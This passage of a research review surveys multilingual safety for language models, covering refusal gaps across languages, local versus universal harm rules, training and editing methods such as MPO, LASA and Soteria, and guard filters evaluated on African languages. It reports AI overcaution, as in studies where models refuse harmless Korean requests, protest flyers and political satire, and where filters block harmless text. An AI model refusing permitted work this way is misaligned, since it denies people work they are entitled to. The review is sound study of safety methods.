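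To check this, Lee and colleagues reduced every request to one or two plain sentences and measured how often the models complied. The average effect of language shrank to 0.9 percentage points, but that average combined opposite effects. Writing in Korean lowered compliance by 4.5 points in the five closed models from American companies and raised it by 6.0 points in five open ones. A developer therefore could not apply the same correction for Korean to every model. Some of the apparent safety was general caution, since models refused harmless requests in Korean up to about twice as often as in English.

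A prompt that names Anheung instead of Groom Lake has the same intent, which is dangerous anywhere, so the change does not create a local harm in Aakanksha and colleagues' sense. Prompts built around local content can give different results. Lee and colleagues cite CAGE, a benchmark in which prompts adapted to Korean culture got harmful answers more often than direct translations did.

The judges' accuracy also depends on language and setting. The panel that agreed best with human experts on the original English prompts had an F1 score of 0.882 on those prompts, but only 0.754 on the versions with Korean wording and a Korean setting. Researchers who use an English-tested judge in another language or setting may therefore miss harm or find it where there is none.

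### When local usage hides a harm

In March 2026 the ADL (Anti-Defamation League), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered questions about the Iran war in English and Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports that all four rejected antisemitic ideas less clearly in Persian. In one question, ADL asked the models whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a common derogatory adjective in Persian. Gemini called the term antisemitic in English but rarely did so in Persian, where it mostly discussed strategy and national interests.

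The ADL suggests that the word often appears in Persian text without comment, so a model trained on that text learns to use it the same way. Persian-speaking annotators may overlook it for the same reason. This complicates tailoring, because local data and annotators can bring local prejudices as well as local knowledge. The ADL recommends something closer to a universal method, in which a model that can explain in English why the term is offensive should apply that knowledge in every language.

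The evidence is less precise than a benchmark. Researchers compared the answers by close reading, mostly of machine translations from Persian, and a native speaker reviewed only 20. The ADL reports 800 responses, but asking eight questions ten times in each language on four chatbots would produce 640. Some of the gap was unrelated to culture. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none, and some Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical after it had begun.

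### Does local harm require a method for each language?

Step 4 of the argument for tailoring draws a conclusion about languages from facts about places, but languages and places often don't match. For example, English is spoken in both Canada and Singapore, which have different cannabis laws. In the English part of Aya Red-teaming, the writers labelled 42% of the prompts as local, including one about girls in Malaysia.

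Protection can also vary widely within a language. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested models in English and Portuguese on attacks designed to produce hate speech against different minorities. A single model's success in resisting these attacks varied by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. A separate Portuguese method would not fix this unless its developers also checked each group. But when Brito and colleagues trained a small model, it became better at protecting groups absent from the training data, so some protection can transfer.

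A universal method can also take local facts as input. Zaghouani and colleagues note that operators can change the list of harms in Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, without retraining it. Azmi and colleagues similarly asked GPT-4o to judge whether an answer would offend believers "in the Indonesian context". A chatbot could likewise use the same model weights for everyone and change only the rules that define harm to suit the user's country.

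This is cheaper than training a model for each place, but it still takes local work to write the rules and keep them up to date as slang and politics change. The model's training data must also cover the place well enough for the model to apply them. For example, an instruction to consider the Indonesian context does little to help with Kuda Lumping, a Javanese trance dance that appears in IndoSafety, if the training data never mentioned it. Local training examples may still be the better way to fill such gaps.

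### Whose norms count

Whoever writes local rules must also decide which local people to listen to. *IndoSafety* treats advocacy of regional separatism as a harm and counts refusal as the safe response. A supporter of independence for Papua might call that refusal censorship. Hiring native speakers does not settle the question, because there are native speakers on both sides.

The problem is more serious when the local norm is a law against criticising the government. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested ten models from six companies. Researchers asked in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of the requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively enforce laws against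 such criticism, and 14% of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand and cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from an Australian internet address.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the requests about restrictive places and 16% of the others. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, respectively, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. A developer can therefore avoid this gap in refusal rates, at least on these two kinds of request.

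The study does not show that any company adapted its model to these laws. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, which might be training data, safety training, deliberate restrictions or some combination, and it warns that a model's own explanations are unreliable. The refusals also did not closely match local law. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places.

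Still, the study shows what deliberate tailoring could lead to. If advice about marijuana is a local harm because some countries forbid it, then so is a flyer against the Thai king. A developer who defined harm by local law would deliberately cause the kind of refusal that the Oversight Board criticises.

Training data in a local language can also carry a government's views without anyone intending it. Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data and evidence that it influences answers about China. In an example from the Associated Press's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. A safety method built from Chinese text could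 spread such views to Chinese speakers in Taiwan and Singapore.

Supporters of tailoring can reply that ignoring local norms also imposes norms. Krasnodębska and colleagues write in their review that the mostly English data behind safety work reflects Western cultural norms. A developer who applies one definition of harm everywhere therefore exports those norms, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. The ADL says it applied a Western framework to Persian answers. The Oversight Board relies on international human rights law, which has a better claim to be universal, but the five restrictive governments do not follow it on this point.

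This reply is a convincing argument against calling a single rulebook neutral, but it does not show that models should follow every local norm. Developers can teach a model what an insult means in Persian without endorsing anyone's politics. When norms conflict, developers need a reason for choosing one, and they should say which they chose. Social media companies sometimes handle such conflicts by blocking content only in the country whose law forbids it. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer and which country's law it was. With both practices in place, a Thai speaker in Sydney could get the flyer, and one in Bangkok would learn why the model refused.

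## Training and editing methods designed for multilingual safety

Researchers who build safety methods specifically for multilingual models mostly set local norms aside. They try to make a model refuse in other languages the requests it already refuses in English. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *MPO*, arguing that safety guidelines are universal principles, so developers can reasonably transfer safety behaviour from a model's strongest language to the rest.

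A method that treats all languages alike does not necessarily need less safety data in each one. MPO trains the model towards the same goal in every language but needs translated safety examples in all of them. Soteria edits different weights for each language, yet it needs no safety examples in the language it is meant to protect.

### Matching the English preference for refusal

MPO, short for Multilingual reward gaP Optimization, relies on a measure of how strongly a model prefers refusing to complying. Take a harmful request $x$ in language $t$, a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, the reward gap is:

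$$RG^t = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals, and longer texts are less probable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap over 100 requests was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. In English, a typical refusal token was therefore almost five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe answer ($e^{1.58} \approx 4.9$), but in Bengali it was only 4% more probable. Unsafe answers also tended to be more common in languages with small gaps.

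MPO trains the model to bring the gap in each target language close to the English one. For each request, it minimises:

$$(\beta \, RG^t - RG^{en})^2 + \lVert h^{en} - h^{en}_{ref} \rVert^2$$

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model, and $\beta$ is a constant that Zhao and colleagues set to 1 for Llama. If the gap for a request is 1.5 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, the first term is 2.1. Raising the Swahili gap to 1.2 reduces the first term to 0.09. The second term penalises changes in the model's activations on English requests, which protects its existing abilities in English.

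Zhao and colleagues built their training data from only 100 English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, which they machine-translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They counted every reply except a meaningful refusal as a failure, even if it was irrelevant to the request. On MultiJail, Llama's average failure rate fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, while the best of nine other training methods reached 11.5% with the same data. Gemma-2-9B's rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 37.6% to 30.3%, and in Swahili it still failed on 92.4% of requests. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's weak Swahili, which often led to unrelated replies.

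The results depend heavily on the source language. Using the Bengali gap as the target instead of the English one raised Llama's average failure rate to 58.2%, far above that of the untrained model. The formula squares the difference between a language's gap and the target, so it penalises a gap that is too large as much as one that is too small, and a weak source language therefore shrinks the gaps of stronger languages. (Zhao and colleagues write that training preserves or enlarges a gap that already exceeds the target, but the squared term shrinks it.) For Qwen, Chinese was a better source than English, with an average failure rate of 30.3% compared with 35.6%.

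Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation changed little in Llama and Gemma, apart from some gains in mathematics outside English. However, every training example rewards a refusal, and the safety tests contain only harmful requests, so the tests can't show whether MPO makes a model refuse harmless ones.

### Training at the layer where meaning dominates

LASA tries to do without safety data in the languages it protects. It first looks for the layer at which activations depend most on what a request means and least on its language, using the silhouette score, a measure of how well a grouping fits a set of points. For one activation, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is:

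$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The score is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and negative when points lie closer to another group than to their own. *LASA* computes the average score twice at each layer, first with requests grouped by language, then with each request grouped with its translations, so that "How can I build a bomb?" and its Swahili version belong together. The "semantic bottleneck" is the layer where the second score exceeds the first by the most, which was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

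Two training stages follow:

1. With the model's weights frozen, the researchers train a small classifier on the activations at the bottleneck to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
2. They then fine-tune the model to take the classifier's verdict into account. When the classifier detects harm, the system inserts a short note before the answer telling the model to refuse in the user's language.

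Both stages used safety data only in English, Chinese and Korean, and the tests covered seven more languages. The next table shows unsafe response rates in percent for two of these seven, averaged over MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench. KTO, a method related to DPO, learns from single answers marked good or bad. LASA also uses KTO for fine-tuning, so the difference between the last column and the KTO column shows what the classifier adds.

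| Model and language | Untrained | KTO | MPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 52.0 | 22.0 | 29.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali | 52.0 | 12.0 | 16.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 71.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 39.5 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 10.5 |

The classifier made a very large difference for Swahili in Qwen and almost none for Bengali in Llama. MPO, here trained on the same three languages, did worse than LASA in all four cases. These results are some of the best evidence that a method can protect languages absent from its safety data, although the measurements are least reliable for Swahili. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with human labels on 96.5% of a sample of 200, but on only 80% of the Swahili answers.

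Training the classifier at the last layer of Llama instead of the bottleneck raised the average unsafe response rate over the ten languages from 2.8% to 8.0%, which is worse than KTO alone (4.4%). This fits Upadhyaya and Sikdar's finding that safety features overlap most between languages in the middle of the network.

These rates are not comparable with those from Zhao and colleagues' own tests. On MultiJail in Swahili, Zhao and colleagues reported a failure rate of 98.1% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. *LASA*, which did not treat an irrelevant reply as unsafe in itself, reported an unsafe response rate of 56.0%.

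LASA depends on the model understanding the request. Its classifier recognised harm in Swahili more accurately in Qwen2.5 models that scored higher on a Swahili knowledge test. LASA also had trouble with harm that the user only hints at. When requests used emoji loosely related to their meaning, LASA reduced Llama's unsafe response rate from 33% to 11%, while ORPO, an ordinary training method, reduced it to 4%. Many local harms are similarly indirect, so a classifier trained on English, Chinese and Korean examples may miss them.

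Scores on most tests of general ability changed little. *LASA* considers only clearly harmful or clearly harmless requests, which leaves out those most likely to cause false refusals. If LASA's classifier misclassifies harmless Amharic prompts that resemble harmful ones, as the English-trained classifier did, the system will tell the model to refuse them.

### Training the pathways behind refusal

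*Who Bridges Safety?* also looks for something that languages share inside the network, but at the level of neurons instead of whole layers. The method has four steps:

1. In each layer, find the neurons that contribute most to refusing harmful requests in a given language, and discard those that also contribute most to ordinary answers.
2. Link two of these neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first noticeably changes the second. The links make up that language's safety pathways.
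3. Identify the pathways that the language shares with English.
4. Fine-tune the model on harmful English requests with safe answers, together with translations of both. Change only the weights tied to the English pathways, which include all the shared ones. These are less than 1% of the model's weights.

To test whether the shared pathways matter, the researchers set the neurons in them to their average activation on harmless requests. In Qwen3-8B, the unsafe response rate on one test rose from 32.5% to 91.7% in languages other than English. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways left the rate at 32.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the shared-pathway neurons raised the rate from 31.4% to 52.7%, so refusal seems to depend less on those neurons in that model.

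The training results were also mixed, and finding the safety pathways was clearly worth the effort in only one of the three models. In Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning these pathways left an unsafe response rate of 8.3% on MultiJail, compared with 26.9% for random pathways of the same size and 24.9% for LoRA, a widely used method that trains only a small number of added parameters. But LoRA did just as well in Gemma-2-9B (2.5% for both) and nearly as well in Llama (5.9%, compared with 5.0% for the pathways).

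*Who Bridges Safety?* also reports a clear advantage over MPO on MultiJail, with unsafe answer rates of 2.3% against 7.4% in Gemma and 4.6% against 6.2% in Llama. This comparison is doubtful. The figures for MPO and the untrained models are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published, so the researchers probably copied them instead of repeating the tests. In another of their experiments, untrained Gemma gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the Bengali requests, not the 20.3% listed in the comparison. At least part of the advantage may therefore come from the two teams counting unsafe answers differently.

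The researchers also trained Gemma five times, each time leaving a different language out of the training data and then testing the model in that language.

| Language left out | Unsafe response rate before training | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Korean | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Afrikaans | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Hungarian | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Nepali | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Every language benefited from training on the others, though Bengali benefited less than Korean or Nepali. In the main experiment, which included Bengali in the training data, Bengali's rate fell to 4.1%.

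Training on English data alone lowered the average rate for Gemma but not for Qwen3. Gemma's rate fell from 12.3% to 3.9% with English data, and to 2.3% with data in all the languages. Qwen3's rate was 23.4% with English data, no better than before training, and 8.3% with data in all the languages. A model may therefore have a shared pathway that is not enough to spread what it learns from English examples to other languages.

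*Who Bridges Safety?* is the only study in this section that directly measured refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest's English prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3, the model in which the pathways were most useful. The study checked other languages only with exam questions, and the models refused almost none of them. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed in Llama and rose slightly in Qwen3.

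### Editing the parts tied to one language

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, look instead for what is particular to each language. Their method edits attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. For a language such as Tamil, the procedure is:

1. Translate five ordinary exercises into Tamil, such as giving the opposite of a word or naming a country's capital.
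2. Show the model correctly solved examples and record the average output of each head.
3. Scramble the answers in the examples, which makes the model less likely to answer the next question correctly. Restore the recorded output of one head at a time and measure how far the probability of the correct answer recovers. The heads that help most are the important ones for Tamil.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model to give harmful answers, then subtract the original weights from those of the copy. The result is a "harm vector", which records how each weight changed as the model became harmful.
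5. Subtract a multiple of the harm vector from the original model, but only in the output weights of the important heads, about 3% of all parameters.

If a weight in one of those heads is 0.50 in the original model and 0.56 in the harmful copy, subtracting the difference once from the original weight gives 0.44. The edit moves the model in the opposite direction from the harmful training.

Only the choice of attention heads is specific to Tamil. The exercises used to choose them are unrelated to safety, and the harm vector is the same for every language. But in Llama, the most important heads for high- and medium-resource languages were mostly in layers 12 to 20, while those for low-resource languages were in layers 28 to 31. This seems to favour a separate edit for each language, since one edit in the middle layers could miss the heads that matter most for Tamil.

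### One edit for all languages

Banerjee and colleagues also built SoteriaU, a version that makes one edit for all languages. It uses heads that rank near the top in at least nine of the 12 languages they studied (75%). They tested both versions on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The table shows the unsafe response rates they report on XSafety, in percent, averaged over the four models.

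| Languages | Unedited | Soteria | SoteriaU |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish) | 8.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Medium-resource (Bulgarian, Hindi, Thai, Arabic) | 8.5 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Telugu, Tamil) | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two options, because both versions use the same models, harm vector and prompts. Choosing heads separately for each language lowered the rate by about one percentage point more than the universal edit did in the high- and medium-resource languages, but the universal edit did slightly better in the low-resource ones. The low-resource result is surprising, because a head could qualify for SoteriaU by being important only in the nine high- and medium-resource languages.

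SoteriaU's advantage over Soteria in low-resource languages is too small to rely on, and it comes almost entirely from Qwen2, where the average was 6.3% with Soteria and 4.3% with SoteriaU. Soteria did better in Llama, and the two were about equal in Mistral and Phi. Mistral and Phi also had little room to improve, because before editing they gave unsafe answers to only 2% of the Tamil prompts, compared with 11% and 8% of the English ones. They probably wrote Tamil too badly to be dangerous. XSafety doesn't include Tamil or Telugu, so Banerjee and colleagues used Google Translate to add them.

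The comparison covers only one way a method can depend on language, which is the choice of weights to change. Both versions use the same definition of harm, and neither learns from safety examples written by local people, so the small difference between them does not measure the value of such examples. The experiment also does not show that SoteriaU would protect speakers of other languages, because all 12 test languages helped determine which heads it edits.

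SoteriaU reduced unsafe responses less evenly across languages on MultiJail, where the models started with much higher unsafe response rates. Averaged over the four models, the rate fell from 28.6% to 12.7% in the high-resource languages, but only from 29.6% to 19.3% in the medium-resource ones and from 25.6% to 17.4% in the low-resource ones. Soteria's results on the same test are hard to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues write that its rates in low-resource languages rarely fell below 40%, but in their table most of the models were already below that before editing.

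Banerjee and colleagues report that Soteria barely affected general ability, with scores on two standard English tests changing by at most 0.1 points. But Soteria edits the heads that matter most for a given language, so English tests could miss damage to a model's Tamil or Bengali. Upadhyaya and Sikdar saw this kind of damage in Hindi. Banerjee and colleagues also don't report how often the edited models refuse harmless requests.

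### What another language costs

For each method, the table shows what a developer would have to prepare to extend it to speakers of one more language, and whether anyone has tested the method on languages absent from its safety training.

| Method | Material needed for the new language | Tests on languages left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | Translated harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer | Seven languages, in the experiments with LASA |
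| Safety pathways | Translated harmful requests with safe answers | Five languages, in Gemma only |
| LASA | None | Seven languages |
| Soteria | Translated everyday exercises | Does not apply, as the edit uses no safety examples in any target language |
| SoteriaU | None, if the developer keeps the same heads | None |

LASA and SoteriaU are therefore the only fully language-agnostic methods here, and only LASA has evidence from languages left out of its safety training. Even that evidence may be flawed, because finding the bottleneck requires translations of the same requests into several languages, and the examples in *LASA* include Swahili and Bengali. Both were left out of the safety training, but they may have influenced which layer the researchers chose.

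MPO and the pathway method share a goal across languages but still use parallel data in each target language. Getting this data may take little work in practice. MPO worked with 100 translated requests per language, and Zhao and colleagues found that MPO still beat the other methods when a smaller, less accurate translation model produced the data. The latent gate of Aziz and colleagues needs a similar amount, 64 local prompts, to set its threshold. A developer could try both kinds of method with little effort in a language that has usable machine translation.

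## Filters outside the model

Retraining or editing a model to protect speakers of one language can affect speakers of every other language. A guard model avoids this problem because it checks prompts and answers from outside the main model. An operator can replace the Swahili filter without affecting Hindi speakers. An operator can also filter a closed model without access to its activations.

The operator can translate all text into English and use an English filter, train one filter on many languages, or build a filter for a single language or region.

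### What a filter's score means

Studies usually compare filters by their F1 score. With recall as the share of harmful texts caught and precision as the share of alarms that are correct, the formula is:

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and a filter flags 80 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones. Its recall and precision are both 80%, so its F1 score is 80. A filter that flagged all 200 prompts would be useless, but it would still score 67, because its recall would be 100% and its precision 50%. On a balanced test, a filter with a score in the sixties may therefore have little ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

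### Translating everything into English

In the first design, a translation model turns each prompt into English and an English filter labels the translation. If the label is "safe", the main model receives the original prompt, and its answer then goes through the same two steps. Adding a language requires no new safety data, as long as the translator covers it.

When a system translates text into English and then filters it, the success rates of the two steps multiply. If translation preserves the harm in 80% of harmful texts and the English filter catches 95% of those, the system catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, assuming the filter misses the texts whose harm was lost in translation. A filter that reads the original language would do better if it caught more than 76%, even if it were much worse than the English filter is in English.

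Machine translation into widely spoken languages may rarely change whether a text is harmful. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had annotators label English texts and their machine translations into 16 languages, including French, Hindi and Thai. The majority labels for originals and translations agreed almost perfectly (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual annotators agreed with one another much less (0.46), so the choice of annotator mattered more than the translation. But the texts were originally in English, and slang that a Thai teenager types may be harder to translate. The result also doesn't cover languages such as Twi or Wolof.

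Translation also causes false alarms. Suppose that the English filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless text, and that translation makes 3% of harmless text look harmful. The filter then blocks 95% of that 3% and 5% of the remaining 97%, or 7.7% of all harmless text. On a balanced test, this system would have a respectable F1 score of 83. In real traffic, where perhaps 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, it would block 76 harmful requests and 762 harmless ones. For English speakers, the same filter would block 95 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones.

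The operator also pays for a second model, the translator, and waits for it to finish, once for the prompt and once for the answer. Qwen Team offers a version of Qwen3Guard that checks each token as the main model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer midway. A translator usually needs at least a clause before it can start, which would delay such checks. However, the filter itself processes fewer tokens, because text usually takes fewer tokens in English.

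Even a perfect translation may not help an English filter recognise a local insult that its training data never covered.

### One filter for many languages

PolyGuard is a single filter for 17 languages, including Arabic, Czech, Korean and Swedish. Kumar and colleagues made it by fine-tuning general language models on 1.91 million examples. About 77% of these are machine translations of one English safety dataset, and each translation kept the label of the English original. The rest are real conversations between users and chatbots, which GPT-4o labelled.

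Kumar and colleagues trained versions of PolyGuard on only the translations or only the real conversations. On their own test, which consists of translated prompts, the Qwen2.5 version scored 85.0 after training on translations and 64.7 after training on real conversations. On a set of outside multilingual tests, it scored 74.6 either way, even though there were less than a third as many real conversations as translations. The translations seem to have helped mostly on the test that was also translated, although a much smaller version of PolyGuard benefited from them on other tests too.

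Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects and has 1.19 million training examples. Thirteen languages account for more than 94% of the data, which leaves about 67,000 examples for all the others. Qwen Team breaks the data down by language but not by whether it was translated. By comparison, Llama Guard supports eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish.

Qwen Team tested PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard on RTP-LX, a set of prompts for measuring how well models detect toxic text. The table shows F1 scores for PolyGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard model, which flags "controversial" content only in strict mode.

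| Language | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.2 | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Chinese | 89.1 | 90.6 | 62.4 |
| Spanish | 89.0 | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| French | 89.4 | 90.8 | 68.9 |
| Japanese | 90.2 | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Korean | 86.9 | 86.2 | 54.9 |
| Arabic | 84.9 | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| Indonesian | 74.6 | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| 30 other languages (average) | 78.6 | 83.9 | 43.9 |

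In strict mode, Qwen3Guard came close to its English score in most of the large languages and did fairly well in the others, which is good evidence for a shared filter. More safety data in a language did not reliably produce a better score. Indonesian makes up 5.4% of Qwen3Guard's data, more than Arabic or French, and is not among PolyGuard's 17 languages, yet the two filters scored almost the same in Indonesian.

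Using a single setting for all languages can still hurt performance much more in some than in others. Switching from strict to loose mode lowered the score by 11.5 points in Spanish and 17.3 in English, but by 44.9 in Arabic. An operator who chose loose mode after looking only at English results would badly underestimate the effect on Arabic speakers.

The gap between languages also depends on the test. In Kumar and colleagues' own experiments, PolyGuard's F1 score on MultiJail prompts was 93.9 in English and 86.4 in the other languages. On XSafety, the scores were 72.1 and 35.3. However, the labels for both tests came from automatic classifiers, which may be less accurate outside English.

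OMNIGuard, which Aziz and colleagues compared with their latent gate, is also a filter shared across languages, but it uses the main model's activations instead of the text. It relies on a request and its translations producing similar activations. This approach avoids running a second large model, but it requires access to the main model's activations. Any weakness in those activations also affects the filter, such as Qwen2.5-7B's trouble with harmless Amharic requests that sound dangerous.

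### Local rules in African languages

None of the large shared filters focuses on African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards on ten African languages, including Akan, Hausa, Luganda and Zulu. Experts in six African countries, such as health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written questions to provoke bad answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should behave in the expert's country. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into the African languages, and the guards had to find the conversations that broke the rules.

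The table shows F1 scores. The first five guards have fixed categories of harm, while the last three can apply whatever rules an operator gives them.

| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard (8B) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
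| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Seven of the eight guards did worse when both texts were in an African language than when both were in English. PolyGuard was the exception, but its scores were low throughout. About half of the conversations broke the rules, so a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67, more than PolyGuard scored in any column. The guards with fixed categories did badly partly because their categories may not cover violations of local rules, which is a problem in English too.

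Abdullahi and colleagues call the last column "full localization". The content is local, but the wording is machine-translated, and text written by native speakers might well be harder.

The first column also gives a rough upper limit on what translation could achieve. If a translator could perfectly recover the original English from the African-language text, the 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard would score 97.3 instead of 78.3, and CultureGuard would score 86.8 instead of 67.0. A gain of up to about 20 points makes translation worth testing. Real translators would achieve less, particularly on text not originally written in English.

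Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better when the rules stayed in English, the larger one by almost 30 points. An operator could therefore write rules in English that define harm for Ghana and apply them to conversations in Akan, without building a separate filter for Akan. Poor translation of the rules may explain some of the difference. The automatic quality score for the Igbo translations averaged 92% for conversations but only 43% for rules, although Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the pairs in which either score was too low. DynaGuard, however, did better with translated rules, so an operator would need to test each guard before choosing the language of its rules.

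General-purpose models not trained as filters did at least as well as the best guards. DeepSeek-3.1 scored highest when both texts were in an African language (80.6), and Llama-3.3-70B scored highest with English rules (87.6). Applying unfamiliar rules in Akan or Ewe seems to depend more on general ability than on training in safety classification. But the general-purpose models are far larger than most guards, so running one on every message would cost much more.

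### A filter for one region

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a small filter for ten African languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Twi and Wolof. A language model wrote scenarios about harms in particular countries, such as fraudsters in Goma posing as a refugee agency, and native speakers checked that the scenarios were plausible. The model then wrote two safe and two unsafe English prompts for each scenario, and three native speakers labelled every prompt. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, which native speakers corrected. This gave about 950 training prompts per language, and the researchers added English prompts about countries across Africa.

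The resulting filter is regional in content but multilingual, because it uses one set of weights for all ten languages and English. Even this regional filter therefore relies on sharing between languages from several unrelated families.

Azime and colleagues found that the small regional filter was competitive with ShieldGemma, a general-purpose guard from Google with about 30 times as many parameters. This direct comparison favours the regional filter, which was trained on other prompts from the same dataset. ShieldGemma also performed poorly in the African languages, averaging 53.1 on a version of F1 that covers both safe and unsafe prompts, where random guessing would score about 50. The experiment shows that a small filter can match or beat a weak baseline, which matters where computing power is scarce, but it does not show that regional filters are better in general.

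AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general-purpose model with extra training in African languages, did better on the same test. It averaged 90.6, the highest score among the openly available models. This suggests that greater proficiency in the languages may help at least as much as regional safety data. But other general-purpose models also beat the guards, so the extra language training does not explain the whole advantage.

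In these languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while most other guards tended to block harmless prompts. Azime and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried to use commercial models to judge chatbot answers. With Claude Fable 5, 3.4% of judgements about harmless English prompts failed or were refused, compared with 10.8% for harmless prompts in African languages. Stricter filtering in those languages would miss less harm but block more harmless prompts.

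### When filters react to words

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* argues that missed harm and wrongful blocking have the same cause: filters learn to classify a message by its vocabulary and form instead of by what the sender is doing with it. So they block people who use a slur affectionately within their own group, and fail to protect a child from a stranger who writes politely. A message that asks a child to keep a chat secret from her mother may come from a groomer or from a brother planning a surprise present. Because the wording can be identical, a filter needs information about who is writing to whom.

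A list of offensive words is of little use in another language, but people ask for secrecy, demand money and isolate victims in every language. A filter that recognised these acts could use one definition of harm for all languages, although it would still have to interpret text in each one.

The paper tests only the criticism of existing filters. It uses short statements, written or checked by native speakers, in 11 languages. Some are harmless but resemble hate speech, for example because they quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Others are hateful but contain no slurs or swear words. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmless statements a system flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful ones it missed.

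| Language | Keyword list | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Spanish | 36.5 / 62.9 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0 / 100 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The better the keyword list covers a language, the more harmless speech it blocks and the less hate it misses. It flags no harmless Hindi because its Hindi entries are in another script, so counting only false alarms would make it look as if the list serves Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard flags more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language, and it misses more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi.

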